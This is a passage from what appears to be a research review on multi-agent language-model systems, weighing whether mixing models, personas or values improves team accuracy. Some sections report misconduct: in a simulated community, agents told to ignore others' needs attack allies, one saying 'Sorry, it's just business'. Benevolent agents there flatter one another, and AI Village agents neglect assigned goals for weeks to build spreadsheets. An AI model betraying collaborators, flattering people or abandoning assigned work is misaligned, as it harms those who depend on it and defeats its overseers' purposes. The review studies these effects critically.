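| One answer from one model, averaged over the six models | 37% |
| One answer from the best model | 53% |
| One answer from each of the six models, combined | 59% |
| Six answers from the best model, combined | 66% |

The mixed team easily beats the average model and also beats a single answer from the best model. But it loses to six answers from the best model, the same number the team gives. If the models differ in price, a fair test should match the cost or the amount of computation instead of the number of answers.

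### How two agents matched sixteen

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for mixed teams. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on seven tests of arithmetic, logic, science, medicine and common sense. Teams of 2 to 16 agents either voted, answering separately and taking the most common answer, or debated, exchanging answers over four rounds. The teams being compared made the same total number of model calls.

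| Level | What differs among the agents | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones (voting / debate) | Best accuracy at any team size (voting / debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 16 / 16 | 65.5% / 65.5% |
| 2 | Personas | 8 / 12 | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| 3 | Base models | 4 / 4 | 71.5% / 71.3% |
| 4 | Base models and personas | 2 / 2 | 76.9% / 77.4% |

Two agents with different models and personas did slightly better than sixteen identical ones. But the figures for levels 1 and 2 are averages over the three models, so the pair may not have beaten sixteen copies of the best model.

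Yang and colleagues compare the mixture with individual models on only one test, Formal Logic, which has 126 questions. In these results, every team's agents have different personas:

| Agents | Best single model, voting | Mixed models, voting | Best single model, debate | Mixed models, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 48.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| 4 | 54.0% | 52.4% | 44.4% | 53.2% |
| 8 | 52.4% | 55.6% | 38.9% | 53.2% |
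| 12 | 54.0% | 57.9% | 42.9% | 54.8% |
| 16 | 54.8% | 54.0% | 46.8% | 51.6% |

In voting, the mixed team answered between two fewer and five more questions correctly than the best uniform team, a difference that could easily be chance. In debate, its advantage was up to 14 percentage points, mainly because debating had harmed some of the uniform teams. Eight copies of Llama scored 52.4% when they voted and 35.7% after debating. The mixed team lost little by debating, but a uniform team could have avoided the harm by voting instead.

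Some of the gains from personas also look suspicious. GPT-5-mini scored between 0% and 6% on this test without personas and between 35% and 55% with them. Random guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, so the personas may only have fixed a fault in how the model presented its answers.

### Counting independent lines of evidence

Yang and colleagues explain their results by the number of "effective channels", or independent lines of evidence, in what the agents write. Suppose each channel has the same chance *α* of revealing any given piece of the evidence needed for the answer. After *K* channels, the expected share of the original uncertainty that remains is at most

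(1 − *α*)<sup>*K*</sup>

If *α* is 0.3, one channel leaves up to 70% of the uncertainty, two leave up to 49% and eight leave up to 6%. Sixteen agents that all reason the same way may provide little more than one channel.

This formula gives the least information a team can expect to gain. A mixed team with more channels has a higher minimum, but that doesn't prove it will do better. The model also assumes that every new channel is likely to add useful evidence, which is much of what a defender of mixed teams needs to show.

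To estimate the number of channels without knowing the right answers, Yang and colleagues measure how similar each pair of agents' reasoning is in meaning. They put the similarities in a square table, scale it so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and find the table's eigenvalues *λ<sub>j</sub>*, which show how the variation is spread over separate directions. Their estimate is

*K*\* = 2<sup>*H*</sup>, where *H* = −Σ *λ<sub>j</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *λ<sub>j</sub>*

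For two agents whose outputs have similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Identical outputs give a *K*\* of 1, unrelated ones give 2, and a similarity of 0.8 gives about 1.4.

On a test of school science, *K*\* rose from 1.20 for identical agents to 1.52 for agents with different models and personas, and voting accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5%. Personas alone raised *K*\* more than different base models alone did (to 1.35, compared with 1.25), but they raised accuracy less (to 81.5%, compared with 83.8%). Agents can evidently sound different without adding much that is new. Yang and colleagues found that variety among the correct answers predicts accuracy better than *K*\* does. But calculating this variety requires the answer key, and it will tend to rise when more agents are right, because there are more correct answers that can differ.

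### Quality against difference

Li and colleagues examined the same question with about 70 combinations of three small models on each of three tests. A team did better when its members' answers were more accurate and when they were more varied, but accuracy mattered more. A one-standard-deviation rise in accuracy went with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the test, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for variety. Adding a weaker model usually increases variety but lowers average accuracy, so it can easily make the team worse.

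The formula for correlated errors shows when a weaker model is worth adding. Suppose the better model's errors have a variance of 1, and any two of its answers have errors with a correlation of 0.9. Averaging many of its answers then leaves an expected squared error of 0.9. Now let a weaker model supply half the answers. Its errors have variance *v*, a correlation of 0.9 with one another and a correlation of 0.6 with those of the better model. (These correlations are close to the ones found for small models on numerical estimates.) The expected squared error becomes

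(0.9 + 0.9*v* + 1.2√*v*) / 4

| Error variance of the added model | Squared error of the mixed team | Squared error of the better model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 2.0 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

With equal weights, mixing helps until the added model's error variance is about 1.4 times the better model's. With less weight on the weaker model, mixing can still help a little until the ratio reaches 2.25.

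This trade-off helps to reconcile the two studies. Yang and colleagues' three models were about equally good at Formal Logic, so a mixture lost little quality. When sixteen identical copies of each model voted, they scored 44%, 43% and 42%. By contrast, the six models that Li and colleagues mixed on AlpacaEval had win rates from 25% to 53%.

Even when models have similar ability, mixing them does not always improve accuracy. Li and colleagues combined answers from Llama and Qwen models that each scored about 66% alone on a test of general knowledge. Three answers from each gave 70.7%, better than six from Qwen (69.0%) but worse than six from Llama (71.3%). In another experiment, they started by combining 30 answers from Qwen. Adding the Llama model raised accuracy by about two points, while adding a model five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

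A mixed team should be most likely to beat a single model when each member is good at something different. Li and colleagues used three models, one strongest in general knowledge, one in mathematics and one in programming, and tested them on a mix of all three kinds of question. The best of 13 combinations of models scored 60.0%, slightly more than the 59.7% from six answers by the programming model, which had the best overall average. Asking the right specialist six times for each question scored 62.7%. The hospital may also gain more by learning which model to ask about staffing and which to ask about test results than by asking all of them about everything.

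### Later tests at equal cost

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) compared two-model teams with the best single-model team of the same cost, chosen from four models. The largest gains from mixing shrank under this strict comparison but did not disappear. Mixed teams still did worse in the two cases where they had lost most, both on a test of software repair. These are only the largest gains and losses, so we can't infer from them how much a typical mixed team gains.

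Discussion seems to add little to the benefit of mixing. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 230 mixed teams of small models and found that three models debating for three rounds did no better than a vote among nine separate answers from the same models. In 19 cases on knowledge tests, a debating team was at least ten points more accurate than its best member. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting. These results are good evidence for pooling the answers of different small models, although a fairer test would have given the best member nine answers too.

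Mixed teams can also have trouble working together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams of three models in a game. All six scored lower on coordination than the average their three models achieved in uniform teams, by 3.3 percentage points overall. Most scored higher on the game's basic tasks, however. The coordination result resembles the finding that similar models are better at guessing each other's secret words.

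Giving copies of one model different jobs does not guarantee a gain either. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team of a planner, an executor and a checker with one agent that did everything. Even with two to three times as much computation, the team scored the same as the single agent, 73.9%.

Teams whose agents all use the same model can do well through luck alone if someone can identify their best result. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) ran several separate teams of ten agents, all using the small model Qwen3.8-27B, and kept the best team's result. These teams beat five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks at the same price. On a task that involved formalising mathematics, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one team, but eight teams scored 52.0 against 47.9 for five GPT-5.6 Sol agents.

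This is because the small model's teams varied more from run to run. Suppose a strong agent averages 46 points with a standard deviation of 2, and a weaker team averages 40 with a standard deviation of 9. If scores follow bell curves, the best of five strong agents will average about 48, and the best of eight weaker teams about 53. The hospital could use this method for software that it can test automatically, but not for rotas that take months to try out.

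### Agents who see different things

All of these tests gave every agent the same question and the same information. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a study from Harvard and NTT Research, gave agents different experience. Each agent saw a random piece covering one sixteenth of a hidden flag and had to name its country from a list of 28. The agents then talked in randomly chosen pairs, with one telling the other its guess and a one-sentence reason. Each agent could remember the last eight messages it had received.

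The average share of agents who ended with the right answer was highest in groups of 16. The table shows how groups of GPT-4o agents finished. Each range covers several definitions of agreement and of a split:

| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split into camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
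| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

In one game with the French flag, four agents had too little decisive evidence, sixteen agreed on France, and sixty-four split between France and Peru. Pavlova and Tanaka explain such results with a model in which some pieces of a flag point clearly to the true country, some point to a rival, and the rest are ambiguous. For example, a black piece of Yemen's flag rules out Austria, but a red and white piece looks Austrian. Agents with clear evidence keep their belief, and the others copy what they hear.

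If a share *a* of all pieces clearly points to a country, the chance that none of *N* agents has such a piece is (1 − *a*)<sup>*N*</sup>. In one of Pavlova and Tanaka's illustrations, about 29% of pieces clearly point to the true country and 16% to the rival. Four agents then have a 25% chance of lacking clear evidence for the true country, so they may agree on a mistake that none of them can correct. With sixteen agents that chance is only 0.4%, but there is a 94% chance that at least one has clear evidence for the rival, so large groups nearly always contain firm believers on both sides.

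This does not fully explain why accuracy falls in large groups. If ambiguous agents copied both sides equally, the model's average accuracy would never fall as the group grew. Its accuracy peaks and then falls only when Pavlova and Tanaka use the evidence from their actual games, so the decline may partly depend on which pieces the agents happened to see.

Together, 128 agents have probably seen almost the whole flag. A single agent who received all their pieces could easily name the country, just as students who had read the complete file chose the right candidate in the hidden-profile experiments. The group needs its members' different information, but they would do better to share their evidence than their opinions about it.

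Pavlova and Tanaka also found that teams of eight whose members could all see one another's guesses did better when they combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 than when they used only one of the models. The two models were about equally accurate alone but made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted the piece it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country that did not fit. After hearing from others, GPT-5.4 agents with an ambiguous piece were more likely than GPT-4o agents to name another country that fitted it instead of repeating what they had heard. The mixed and single-model teams had the same number of agents, but each combination played only 30 games, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

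Changing only the instructions, to encourage agents more strongly to take the others' guesses seriously, raised average accuracy in these groups from 54% to 81%. In groups that talked in pairs, too much encouragement was harmful because agents relied on other agents who were wrong.

### Crowds of people and models

Different base models learn from much of the same text, so adding people to a team may bring more variety than adding another model. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked 18 models to judge whether news headlines were genuine, and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study. The researchers had made half the headlines false by swapping one group for another, such as men for women. Different models got the same headlines right or wrong far more often than different people did.

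The table gives the accuracy of groups of eight, first with a plain average and then with weights that depended on whether a headline concerned age, ethnicity or gender:

| Group | Plain average | Weights adapted to the headline |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 75% |
| Randomly chosen models | 65% | 70% |
| Models with the best scores on a general test | 65% | 75% |
| People and the best-scoring models | 68% | 81% |

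GPT-4o, the best single model, was right 72% of the time, more often than any plain average. With adapted weights, the mixed crowd clearly beat GPT-4o, although the crowd's human members came from a pool whose average accuracy was only 55%. Weak members helped because they made different mistakes and the method learned when to rely on them.

Plain averaging also strengthened a bias that the models shared. Only a minority of the models showed a significant gender bias on the altered headlines, but the average of all the models did. The adapted weights reduced the mixed crowd's biases enough that they were no longer significant.

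Learning such weights requires past questions with known answers. The hospital could learn from its records when to trust a nurse's forecast of Monday's patients and when to trust a model's, but it has no such records for a problem it has never faced. The study also does not separate the ways people differ, so the useful mistakes may have come from different experience, values or ways of reading a headline.

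### Several voices inside one model

A single model may provide some of the variety that developers seek from a team. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these chains work like conversations among people with different personalities and expertise.

Researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems. An AI judge checked the models' written reasoning for questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between views and attempts to reconcile them. The reasoning models showed more of this behaviour even when their reasoning was no longer than that of the ordinary models. In DeepSeek-R1's solution to a chemistry problem, the judge identified five voices, including a sceptical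 checker and one that recalled similar reactions.

Kim, Lai and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that the judge can tell real speakers apart, but not that a chain of thought contains different speakers, because one writer can also say "wait, that can't be right" and try something else.

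The strongest evidence comes from changing the model's internal activity. Kim, Lai and colleagues found a pattern in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that was active when a text expressed surprise in conversation, as in "Oh!". They strengthened this pattern while the model tried to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the chains of thought contained more conflict and changes of perspective. But they also contained more checking and backtracking, so the model may have improved because it checked its work rather than because it took on different characters.

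Training experiments on small models are consistent with this. When a model with three billion parameters was rewarded only for correct answers in the right format, its output came to include more self-questioning and more changes of perspective. In another experiment, Kim, Lai and colleagues first trained copies of this model on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly. After 40 steps of further training, the dialogue group solved about 38% of new problems and the monologue group 28%. A copy that skipped the first stage eventually caught up with the dialogue group, so in this model the dialogues mainly made learning faster.

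All the voices in these experiments had the same goal, to find the correct answer. The results are therefore evidence that cognitive diversity helps, but not that diversity of values does. They also weaken the claim that cognitive diversity requires separate agents. Kim, Lai and colleagues suggest building teams of agents with varied perspectives and expertise, but they did not test whether such a team would beat one reasoning model using the same amount of computation.

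A single agent could picture the emergency department first as a floor plan and then as a timetable, and use each view to criticise the plans it made with the other. But if it hasn't been given the ambulance records, switching views won't supply the information in them.

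## What happens when AI agents are given different values

The hospital could also tell one agent to care most about the average wait and another to care most about the sickest patients. The mixed teams of models shared one goal, so their results can't show what such instructions would do. Other researchers have given agents different values, and most describe those values using a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

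### Ten values on a circle

Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values that people in many cultures recognise. He arranges them in a circle, which falls into four groups:

| Group | Values and their aims |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement and novelty) |
| Self-enhancement | Hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (control over people and resources) |
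| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (not upsetting others or breaking norms), tradition (respect for inherited customs) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one knows), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

Neighbouring values tend to go together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces survey data from 49 cultural groups. People who wanted control over resources also tended to want achievement (a correlation of 0.33) and to put less weight on concern for others, which is part of universalism (−0.43).

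Members of a group that looks diverse on Schwartz's circle may differ partly in their instrumental preferences, as they may under Heylighen's broad definition of values. For example, a ward head may seek power over the budget only to treat more patients.

### Models start with nearly the same values

Without special instructions, models from rival companies make very similar value choices. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write possible actions that expressed each of the ten values, producing 15,000 questions with four options each. They put the questions to ten American and Chinese models and calculated how often each model chose each value. These frequencies had a correlation of at least 0.99 for every pair of models, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs among 47 people.

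The comparison probably exaggerates how much more people differ from one another than models do. Each person answered only about 107 questions, while most of the models answered all 15,000 in five different wordings, so chance distorts the people's profiles far more. When a question came up twice, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time.

The people's average profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' average profile. The models therefore ranked the values much as an average person would, but without the variation found among people, so a developer who wants agents with different values has to create those differences.

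### Agents from different cultures

*Beyond Alignment* tested whether a short instruction could do this. Each agent had to answer as a typical member of one of 19 national cultures. It then took 223 questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries about such matters as religion, trust and politics. If *x<sub>k</sub>* and *y<sub>k</sub>* are two agents' answers to question *k*, and *Δ<sub>k</sub>* is the largest possible difference on that question, the distance between the agents is

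100 × √(Σ(*x<sub>k</sub>* − *y<sub>k</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>) / √(Σ*Δ<sub>k</sub>*<sup>2</sup>)

If every question had four options and two agents always chose neighbouring options, the distance between them would be 33. A group's diversity is the average distance across all pairs of its agents.

The main test used five agents, representing Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The most common human answers in those countries had a diversity score of 44.07. When all five agents ran on the same base model, the score ranged from 20.44 to 36.12 across the 18 models tested. Newer models were not reliably more diverse. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, while the older GPT-5 mini scored 31.43.

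These scores include some random variation, since groups of five agents who all represented China still scored between 4.57 and 15.21. The human score uses only the most common answers, so it leaves out disagreement within each country. Five individuals from the five countries might differ considerably more.

*Beyond Alignment* evaluated all of the roughly 1.89 million ways to assign one of 18 models to each of five cultures. One mixture of models was 3.18 points more diverse than a comparable single-model group and matched its assigned cultures better. But the most diverse mixture scored only 1.65 points higher than the most diverse single-model group, closing about a fifth of that group's gap to the human score. Across the 18 models, groups whose agents matched their assigned cultures more closely were not clearly more diverse. The correlation was −0.12, which with so few models is compatible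 with a moderate link in either direction.

Contact between the agents reduced their differences further, just as conversation had made their ideas more alike. When each agent could see the other four's answers before answering again, diversity fell by an average of 1.27 points after one round, and further rounds did not restore it in any group tested. This loss was small compared with the gap that existed before the agents had any contact.

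In a final exercise, groups of five agents divided a public budget by choosing among 13 projects, including safety cameras, renewable energy and mental health services. Each agent picked four projects and repeated the choice 20 times, giving each group 400 votes. A group with high value diversity spread its votes over more projects than a group with low diversity. But the two groups represented different countries, so *Beyond Alignment* warns that the result doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

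The exercise also doesn't show that the diverse group made a better decision, because it didn't measure how much good the money did. Agents who want different things will naturally vote for different projects. A wider spread is an advantage if the budget is supposed to represent many kinds of people, but it could be a drawback if two of the projects would do far more good than the rest.

### Agents who meet, talk and write rules

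*Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (Lai, Potter and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which differences developed among agents that had been assigned none. Ten copies of Claude 2.1 attended a virtual "cocktail party". In each of 30 rounds, they could invite one another to chat, accept or refuse invitations, and leave when they liked. They increasingly returned to the same partners. Conversations between frequent partners became less like the average conversation, while those between other pairs became more like it.

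Lai and co-workers then asked for sentences that each contained seven unrelated words. They measured how much the sentences varied in meaning and how many met the requirements:

| Who wrote the sentences | Variance in meaning | Valid sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, asked repeatedly | 0.078 | 82% |
| Pairs the agents had formed themselves | 0.091 | 95% |
| Pairs from distant parts of the network | 0.110 | 93% |

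The distant pairs had a clear advantage in variety, but the self-formed pairs' advantage could easily be due to chance. Lai and colleagues attribute the better validity partly to partners checking each other's work. Two fresh copies of Claude could also have checked each other's work, but the experiment did not include such pairs.

Pairs of agents also played a game in which each received $100 and could put any amount into a common pot. The pot grew by 30% and the players split it equally. Each dollar returned 65 cents to the player who gave it, but the pair earned the most if both gave everything. Agents who had not been at the party gave $72.50 on average, while two pairs from the party gave $87.80 and $97. After meeting a player who gave nothing, agents who had not been at the party cut their contributions by $38.50, while those from the two party groups cut theirs by $20.25 and $13.25.

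This part of the experiment is better evidence for shared values than for different ones. The agents from the party talked about trust and collective benefit, and cooperated because they had come to expect cooperation from each other. Lai and colleagues left open whether models with clashing values would work together well or deceive one another.

*On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with groups of 4, 10 and 30 AI agents, most of which were given values before they interacted. Every agent ran on the same Llama model. The researchers wrote 84 ethical dilemmas, such as a choice between honesty and loyalty. The model wrote stories about these dilemmas, a second model removed the unconvincing ones, and each agent drew its values from a story. Some agents had one value, and others had two neighbouring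 values from Schwartz's circle of values. In uniform groups, all the values came from one of the four parts of the circle, while balanced groups covered the whole circle. A third set of groups received no values.

The agents talked freely for 25 rounds. Each then proposed two rules for governing their community, and they briefly discussed the proposals. Huang, Zhao and colleagues combined the depth of conversation, the quality of the rules and the group's resilience into one score. Balanced groups scored highest, followed by uniform groups and then groups without values. Larger groups did better than smaller ones, though going from 10 agents to 30 helped less than going from 4 to 10. Groups whose agents each held two values proposed 20–30% more high-quality rules than groups whose agents each held one.

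They also classified the rules by the political philosopher they most resembled. Nearly 90% of the rules from agents without values resembled Rousseau's ideas, stressing harmony and consensus. Among the rules from agents with values, 80.3% did, and 15.7% resembled Locke's ideas about individual rights and fair procedure. Two rules picked at random from the agents without values would have about an 18% chance of being different types, compared with about 33% for the agents with values.

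That is a real increase in variety, but the differences between the agents' values may not have caused it. Having values also gave the agents something to care about, which the others lacked. Agents without values mostly made polite small talk, and their conversations jumped between more topics. Comparing balanced groups with uniform ones would separate the two explanations. Huang, Zhao and colleagues report that the balanced groups did better, but don't say by how much.

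In their abstract, they also claim that diversity made the agents' values more stable and that extreme diversity made groups unstable. They surveyed the agents' values every five rounds but report no figures that support either claim. In their results section, they report that the combined score rose all the way from groups without values to fully balanced ones.

More importantly, neither the conversation nor the rule-writing had a right answer. Groups scored higher for discussing serious subjects and writing rules that seemed good, so the study measured how groups behave, not how well they solve problems such as finding out why patients wait so long.

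### Which values agents hold, and whether they differ

Zhang and colleagues used a harsher test, in which a community of agents had to keep itself alive. It began with three factories and 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o. Every day each resident chose a factory to work in and used up about one unit of resources. Residents could also explore, give resources away, spend resources to create a new resident, propose merging two factories or attack one another. An attacker killed the victim and took its resources if the attack succeeded, and lost nothing if it failed.

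A factory with *n* workers and maximum output *C* produced

*C* / (1 + *e*<sup>−0.3(*n* − 6)</sup>)

The maximum outputs of the three factories add up to 25 units a day. If 25 residents divide evenly among the factories, the formula gives about 17, which is too little to feed them. If they merge everything into one factory, it gives almost 25. The community therefore has to organise itself or shrink.

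In the main experiments, every resident received the same paragraph, which told it to embrace or reject one of Schwartz's values. These were some of the effects:

| Value | All residents embraced it | All residents rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The population was stable | The population soon collapsed |
| Security | The population was stable | The population soon collapsed |
| Power | The population stayed low, with more betrayal | The community became more fragile |
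| Tradition | More cooperation and equality, but less growth | A brief boom, after which the population settled |
| Conformity | Little effect | Little effect |

Some of these results are surprising. Communities that rejected power had little incentive to expand because their members opposed hierarchy so strongly. Benevolent agents cooperated more but also flattered one another more. The general pattern was similar when Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a model from Mistral.

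These results show that which values agents hold matters, but not that agents should hold different values from each other, because everyone in a community had the same instructions. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave the instructions to only 25%, 50% or 75% of the residents.

A simple formula separates the two effects. Let *p* be the share of residents with the instruction, and suppose that the community's result is

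*a* + *bp* + *cp*(1 − *p*)

Here *b* is the effect of the value and *c* is the effect of mixing. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when all residents are alike and largest when they are split evenly. A mixed community will do better than both uniform ones only if *c* is larger than the absolute value of *b*.

Zhang and colleagues found no such peak for benevolence or tradition. The more residents embraced benevolence, or rejected tradition, the better the community tended to do. Mixing may still have had a small benefit, hidden by the larger effect of the value itself. But with benevolence, mixing seems to have done harm. Communities in which everyone embraced it scored nearly twice as high as those in which 75% did, a far bigger jump than the value's effect alone would produce in this formula. Results also changed abruptly once about a quarter of the residents rejected benevolence. Attackers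 lost nothing when an attack failed, so a selfish minority could do a lot of damage.

These results come from three runs for each share, in communities that began with only 15 residents, so chance may account for much of the jump for benevolence. The jump is also hard to explain by values, because GPT-4o already scored 5.48 out of 6 for benevolence on a questionnaire and the instruction raised this only to 5.93.

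Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found a different result in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents harvested a shared resource that grew back over time, as a fish stock does. Altruistic and selfish agents differed in how much they thought each member should take. When the agents followed fixed rules and the resource was plentiful, groups that were half altruistic and half selfish did better. Groups of language models behaved differently. The agents with fixed rules could copy more successful neighbours, so the mixture may have helped by giving them more strategies to choose from. If so, they needed variety only at the start.

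We also cannot assume that human communities would respond to values as these agents did. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language models with people in a repeated game in which players decided whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a network. A group of models could cooperate about as much overall as a human group, even though the individual models followed different rules from people.

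### What agents choose for themselves

In all these experiments, researchers either assigned values or measured what agents said and did on a set task. The AI Village sometimes lets agents choose their own projects. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes it as a long-running community of agents who share a group chat and each have their own computer and memory file. The research group AI Digest started it with four agents, and it now has 27. AI Digest usually sets them a joint goal, such as reducing global poverty, but every few weeks the agents may choose individual goals.

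AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes a week when AI agents chose their own goals. Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an eight-article newsletter about AI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro set out to document faults in the platform, though most of these were probably the agents' own mistakes. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes projects from October 2025, including computer-generated art, news digests and a bot for NASA pictures.

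Agents from the same company sometimes made the same choice. In a later free week, two Claude models both took up philosophical correspondence, while two GPT models decided to empty their email inboxes, which the organisers had suggested as a minor side project (AI Digest, 2025). DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard of the Village's activity. GPT-5 and o3 also shared a habit of neglecting assigned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks, according to the organisers' review of 2025 on the AI Village blog.

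These are differences in passions, but not clearly in values. An agent that enjoys spreadsheets and one that enjoys philosophy might still rank the outcomes of a hospital plan the same way. The agents' choices suggest these interests come partly from the base model, so a developer who wants agents to explore different projects unprompted may do better with several models than with many copies of one.

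Agents that were free to choose their own projects did not always choose different ones, though. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that during one such week in February 2026, the agents worked together on an interactive history of the Village and expanded it from 276 events to 487 in two days. Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site rather than a controlled experiment. Its agents can read one another's plans, and an AI wrote some of the summaries of what they did.

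### Whether a value given by instructions is a real value

A group's performance depends only on how its members choose, so we only need to ask whether an instruction guides an AI agent's choices the way a value guides a person's. We don't need to settle the dispute over whether the agent wants anything for its own sake.

AI agents told to hold a value largely answer questionnaires in line with it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, telling GPT-4o to value power raised its score for power from 3.19 to 5.97 out of 6. Huang, Qin and colleagues asked four models to pick the action that best expressed a given value, and the models were right 88.7% of the time. Their accuracy fell when they had to answer as a person who held that value. The drop was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement.

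Agents are less consistent when they have to act. Huang, Qin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between the values that models claimed on a questionnaire and those they chose in the Reddit scenarios. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that their dialogue often didn't match the values they had stated, even when they reasoned about those values first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue improved the match more reliably than correcting the reasoning. An agent that says it will put the sickest patients first might still write a rota that only shortens the average wait.

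Instructions can nevertheless have serious effects. Zhang and colleagues removed benevolence from some communities by telling agents to be indifferent to others' needs and to focus on their own advantage. In one of these communities, an agent gave a gift to an ally and later attacked that ally with the message "Sorry, it's just business." The agent may have been following its instructions more than pursuing a goal of its own.

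Zhang and colleagues call the effect of such instructions "transient". A developer can give an agent the opposite value by replacing one paragraph with another. People's values usually last for years and influence what they study, whom they meet and what they notice. Page and Muldoon connect values to better problem solving through these influences, but an agent that received its values a minute ago has had no time for them to take effect. The life stories in Huang, Zhao and colleagues' experiment don't supply the missing experience, because the same base model wrote them from what it had already learned.

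An instruction to care about privacy might still help an agent notice the problem at the hospital's assessment desk. But an instruction to look for privacy problems might do the same without changing how the agent ranks the final plans. To test whether the value itself adds anything, researchers could let some agents pursue different values for months, each gathering its own information, and then give them a problem with a known answer. They would compare these agents with others that had the same information but a single goal. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

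## Whether AI systems should be built with different goals

Without such a comparison, the case for giving AI agents different goals rests on arguments, most of them based on human communities. Several writers expect the most capable AI to be a society of agents rather than a single mind, and some of them want those agents to pursue conflicting aims.

### The case for many over one

Singer and Garzino Demo criticize the AI industry for thinking about one model at a time. Benchmarks rank individual models, and forecasters try to predict when the first general intelligence will arrive, as if there would be only one. Singer and Garzino Demo think great discoveries usually come from diverse communities, and they give three reasons.

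A community can consider more hypotheses than a single researcher. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data limited the possible structures of DNA, and Watson and Crick, who had different theoretical tools, used those limits to work out the double helix. Some members of a community can also keep working on an unpopular idea, as a few dissenters did with the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Members can also pursue conflicting aims. A researcher who wants to avoid mistakes should stay close to established results, while one who wants to find something new has to take risks, and few people do both well. Shortly before the Wright brothers flew, the New York Times predicted that powered flight would take at least a million years. The Wrights could ignore such predictions while other researchers continued to follow the evidence.

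Singer and Garzino Demo conclude that developers should train and reward AI models for "varied and partly conflicting objectives" instead of one measure of success. Their most ambitious design resembles a scientific field. Separate groups of agents publish results in a shared database, other groups try to repeat the work without seeing how it was done, and artificial funding agencies decide which groups to support.

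But accuracy and boldness conflict only as ways of working. For example, a cautious engineer and a reckless one can both want to build a machine that flies. The three reasons therefore support giving agents different methods and measures of success, but not different final goals. Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on the Hong-Page theorem, which assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution.

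In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue from evolution and history that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy, but he was part of a system more capable than he was. Evans and his co-authors expect the next leap to come from societies of people and AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

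They compare training models with human feedback, the usual method, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt it can work for billions of agents. They would rely more on institutions such as courts, which work because the judge, attorneys and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. Governments would also need AI systems with distinct values, such as equity and due process, to check the systems of companies and other branches of government. For example, a labour department's AI might examine whether a company's hiring algorithm treats some groups unfairly.

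The court example is weak support for the view that agents need different values. If the role matters more than who fills it, copies of one model could play every part. The hiring audit is stronger support, because a company's own AI may put the company first. But the department only needs an auditor that works for the department, so it could use any capable model that the company does not control.

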